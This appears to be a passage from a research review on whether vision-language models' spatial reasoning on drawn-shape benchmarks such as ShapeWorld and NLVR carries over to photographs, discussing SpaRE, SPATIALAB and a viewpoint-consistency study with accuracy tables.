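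However, a model may fail on drawings because it isn't used to them, and still judge the same relation correctly in a photograph. Suhr and Artzi recommended testing NLVR2 models on the original NLVR as well, because its design controls for cues in both the pictures and the sentences, but they warned that this could be hard for models pretrained on natural images. Kuhnle and colleagues had found that FiLM got much worse at judging simple ShapeWorld statements when it used an image network pretrained on photographs.

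Tests on drawn shapes and on photographs work best together. If a model fails on "left of" in photographs but succeeds with drawn shapes, it probably has trouble recognising the objects or coping with the scene. If it fails on both, the relation itself is more likely the cause. This comparison requires the same model, the same relation and similar sentences in both tests. NLVR and NLVR2 don't allow it because their sentences differ so much.

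### Does synthetic training data help?

If spatial skill carries over from drawings to photographs, training on drawn scenes should improve a model's answers about real ones. In *SpaRE*, Ogezi and Shi (2025) reported large gains on photographs after training on synthetic spatial data, but only the text was synthetic, and the data contain no drawn scenes. They used a language model to turn detailed descriptions of real images, most of them photographs, into questions and answers about position, orientation and distance. This produced 3.4 million question-answer pairs for 455,000 images, with an error rate of about 4% in a sample that people checked.

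The table shows the percentage accuracy of two Qwen2-VL models before and after this training. What's Up tests basic relations such as "left of" and "under", and RealWorldQA has questions about everyday scenes.

| Test | 2B, before | 2B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSR | 70.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 85.4 |
| What's Up, part A | 44.6 | 93.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| 3DSRBench | 46.5 | 54.4 | 49.2 | 57.5 |
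| RealWorldQA | 58.6 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 68.8 |

The largest gain, 49 points on What's Up, is hard to interpret. Another model of the same size, InternVL2-2B, scored 87% on it without this training, so the smaller Qwen model may have had trouble with something specific, such as the answer format. The gains on VSR may also be slightly inflated. VSR's photographs come from the COCO collection, as do some of Ogezi and Shi's training images, so the models may have been trained on some of the test photographs with descriptions of where things were. RealWorldQA is probably a better guide to ordinary use, and the gains on it were five points and one point.

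Ogezi and Shi chose real images because they believed that training on simple geometric scenes generalises poorly to real ones. They cited earlier work for this but didn't train a model on drawn scenes for comparison. They found that more text about spatial relations in real images can help, but whether drawings would also help remains open. CLIP's accuracy on left and right stayed at chance after further training that included computer-generated scenes, which is discouraging but concerns only one kind of model.

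### How models do in realistic scenes

Unlike ShapeWorld, *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses cluttered images. Its 1,400 questions are about images with an average of 21 objects, 12 of them partly hidden. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the two best models and of people when choosing among four answers.

| Category | InternVL3.5-72B | GPT-5 mini | People |
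|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positioning | 66 | 63 | 92 |
| Depth and occlusion | 57 | 55 | 74 |
| Spatial navigation | 55 | 57 | 88 |
| Orientation | 53 | 60 | 92 |
| 3D geometry | 50 | 49 | 94 |
| Size and scale | 49 | 45 | 89 |
| All questions | 55 | 54 | 88 |

Relative positioning, the category closest to ShapeWorld's spatial statements, was the easiest for both models. They were furthest behind people on 3D geometry, which includes questions about whether objects would stay balanced. Drawn shapes don't test 3D geometry, so these results fit the argument that drawings cover the easier part of spatial reasoning. But even on relative positioning the models were at least 25 points behind people, so clutter or more complicated questions must make that part harder too.

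When the models had to write their own answers, GPT-5 mini did best with 41%. People scored only 65%, which suggests that some questions have several reasonable answers or that the grading, done by another language model, was strict. Asking models to reason step by step helped little and often lowered accuracy, although it had helped GPT-4o greatly on RocketScience's pairs of photographs. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

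Wasi and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 40% of their questions and tested it on the rest. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 26% to 37%, while its accuracy on open questions rose by only one point. But the same model had scored 41% on the full multiple-choice test in their main experiment, so it is doubtful that the training improved its spatial reasoning. If training on realistic scenes doesn't even carry over from one answer format to another, we can't assume that a gain on drawn shapes will carry over to photographs.

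### The same answer from every angle

A model can also give steady answers about a scene while using little of the image. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) marked two regions in an image and asked models how many metres apart the regions were. They repeated the question with other views of the same regions, for a total of 1,308 questions about 176 pairs. The true distance doesn't depend on the camera's position, so a model that understands the scene should give the same answer for every view. Many models gave stable answers that were wrong.

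Qwen2-VL-7B's most common answer made up 40% of its responses, and LLaVA-1.6's made up 56%, although the questions covered many different distances. Their answers were off by an average of 6.4 and 7.8 metres, respectively. ZoeDepth, a system built to estimate depth, was off by 4.6 metres, and its most common answer made up only 1% of its responses.

Bhat and Yamasaki concluded that the models relied on learned assumptions about typical distances and largely ignored the images. The errors support this, but the repeated answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a language model tends to reply in round numbers such as "2 metres", as a person would, while ZoeDepth computes a decimal that rarely repeats. Comparing the models with a rule that always gives the same typical distance would show how much they gained from the images.

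The study also relies mostly on computer-rendered rooms rather than photographs, using them for 941 of its 1,308 questions. On the 72 questions about photographs of real rooms, the best model was off by 0.6 metres, while on 295 street scenes Qwen2-VL-7B was off by almost 17 metres. The models were mostly small and open. ShapeWorld has no comparable task, since its distance statements only cover which of two objects is closer to a third.

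The result points to an advantage of generated scenes. A model that ignores the picture will look consistent, because the right answer is the same from every angle. Minimal pairs of ShapeWorld scenes avoid this problem because the two scenes in a pair have different right answers.

### Has anyone compared the scores across models?

No published study seems to have measured how well ShapeWorld or NLVR scores correlate with scores on photographs across a range of models. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* comes close, because it tests the same models on both synthetic and natural images, but its task is to notice which feature stands out rather than to judge whether a sentence is true of an image.

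The existing scores don't show whether results on drawn shapes carry over to photographs. On NLVR2, the three networks from 2019 scored within one point of each other and of chance, so their order is meaningless. N2NMN was the best of the three on NLVR and the worst on NLVR2, but this is not evidence that results on drawings fail to predict results on photographs.

Very few general-purpose models have scores on both NLVR's drawings and NLVR2's photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B was near chance on both, with 53% on the drawings and 54% on the photographs. GPT-4V scored 63% and GPT-4o 81% on Wang and colleagues' 100 NLVR items, while a single combined entry for both models on NLVR2 is 89%. A weak model and a strong one will differ on almost any test, so these scores are not evidence about spatial reasoning in particular.

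A useful study would have to separate spatial skill from general ability. It could score several dozen models on ShapeWorld's left-right statements, VSR's left-right captions and an unrelated test of photographs, then check whether ShapeWorld scores predict VSR scores better than the unrelated test does. The number of models matters more than the number of items. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, which is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a strong one.
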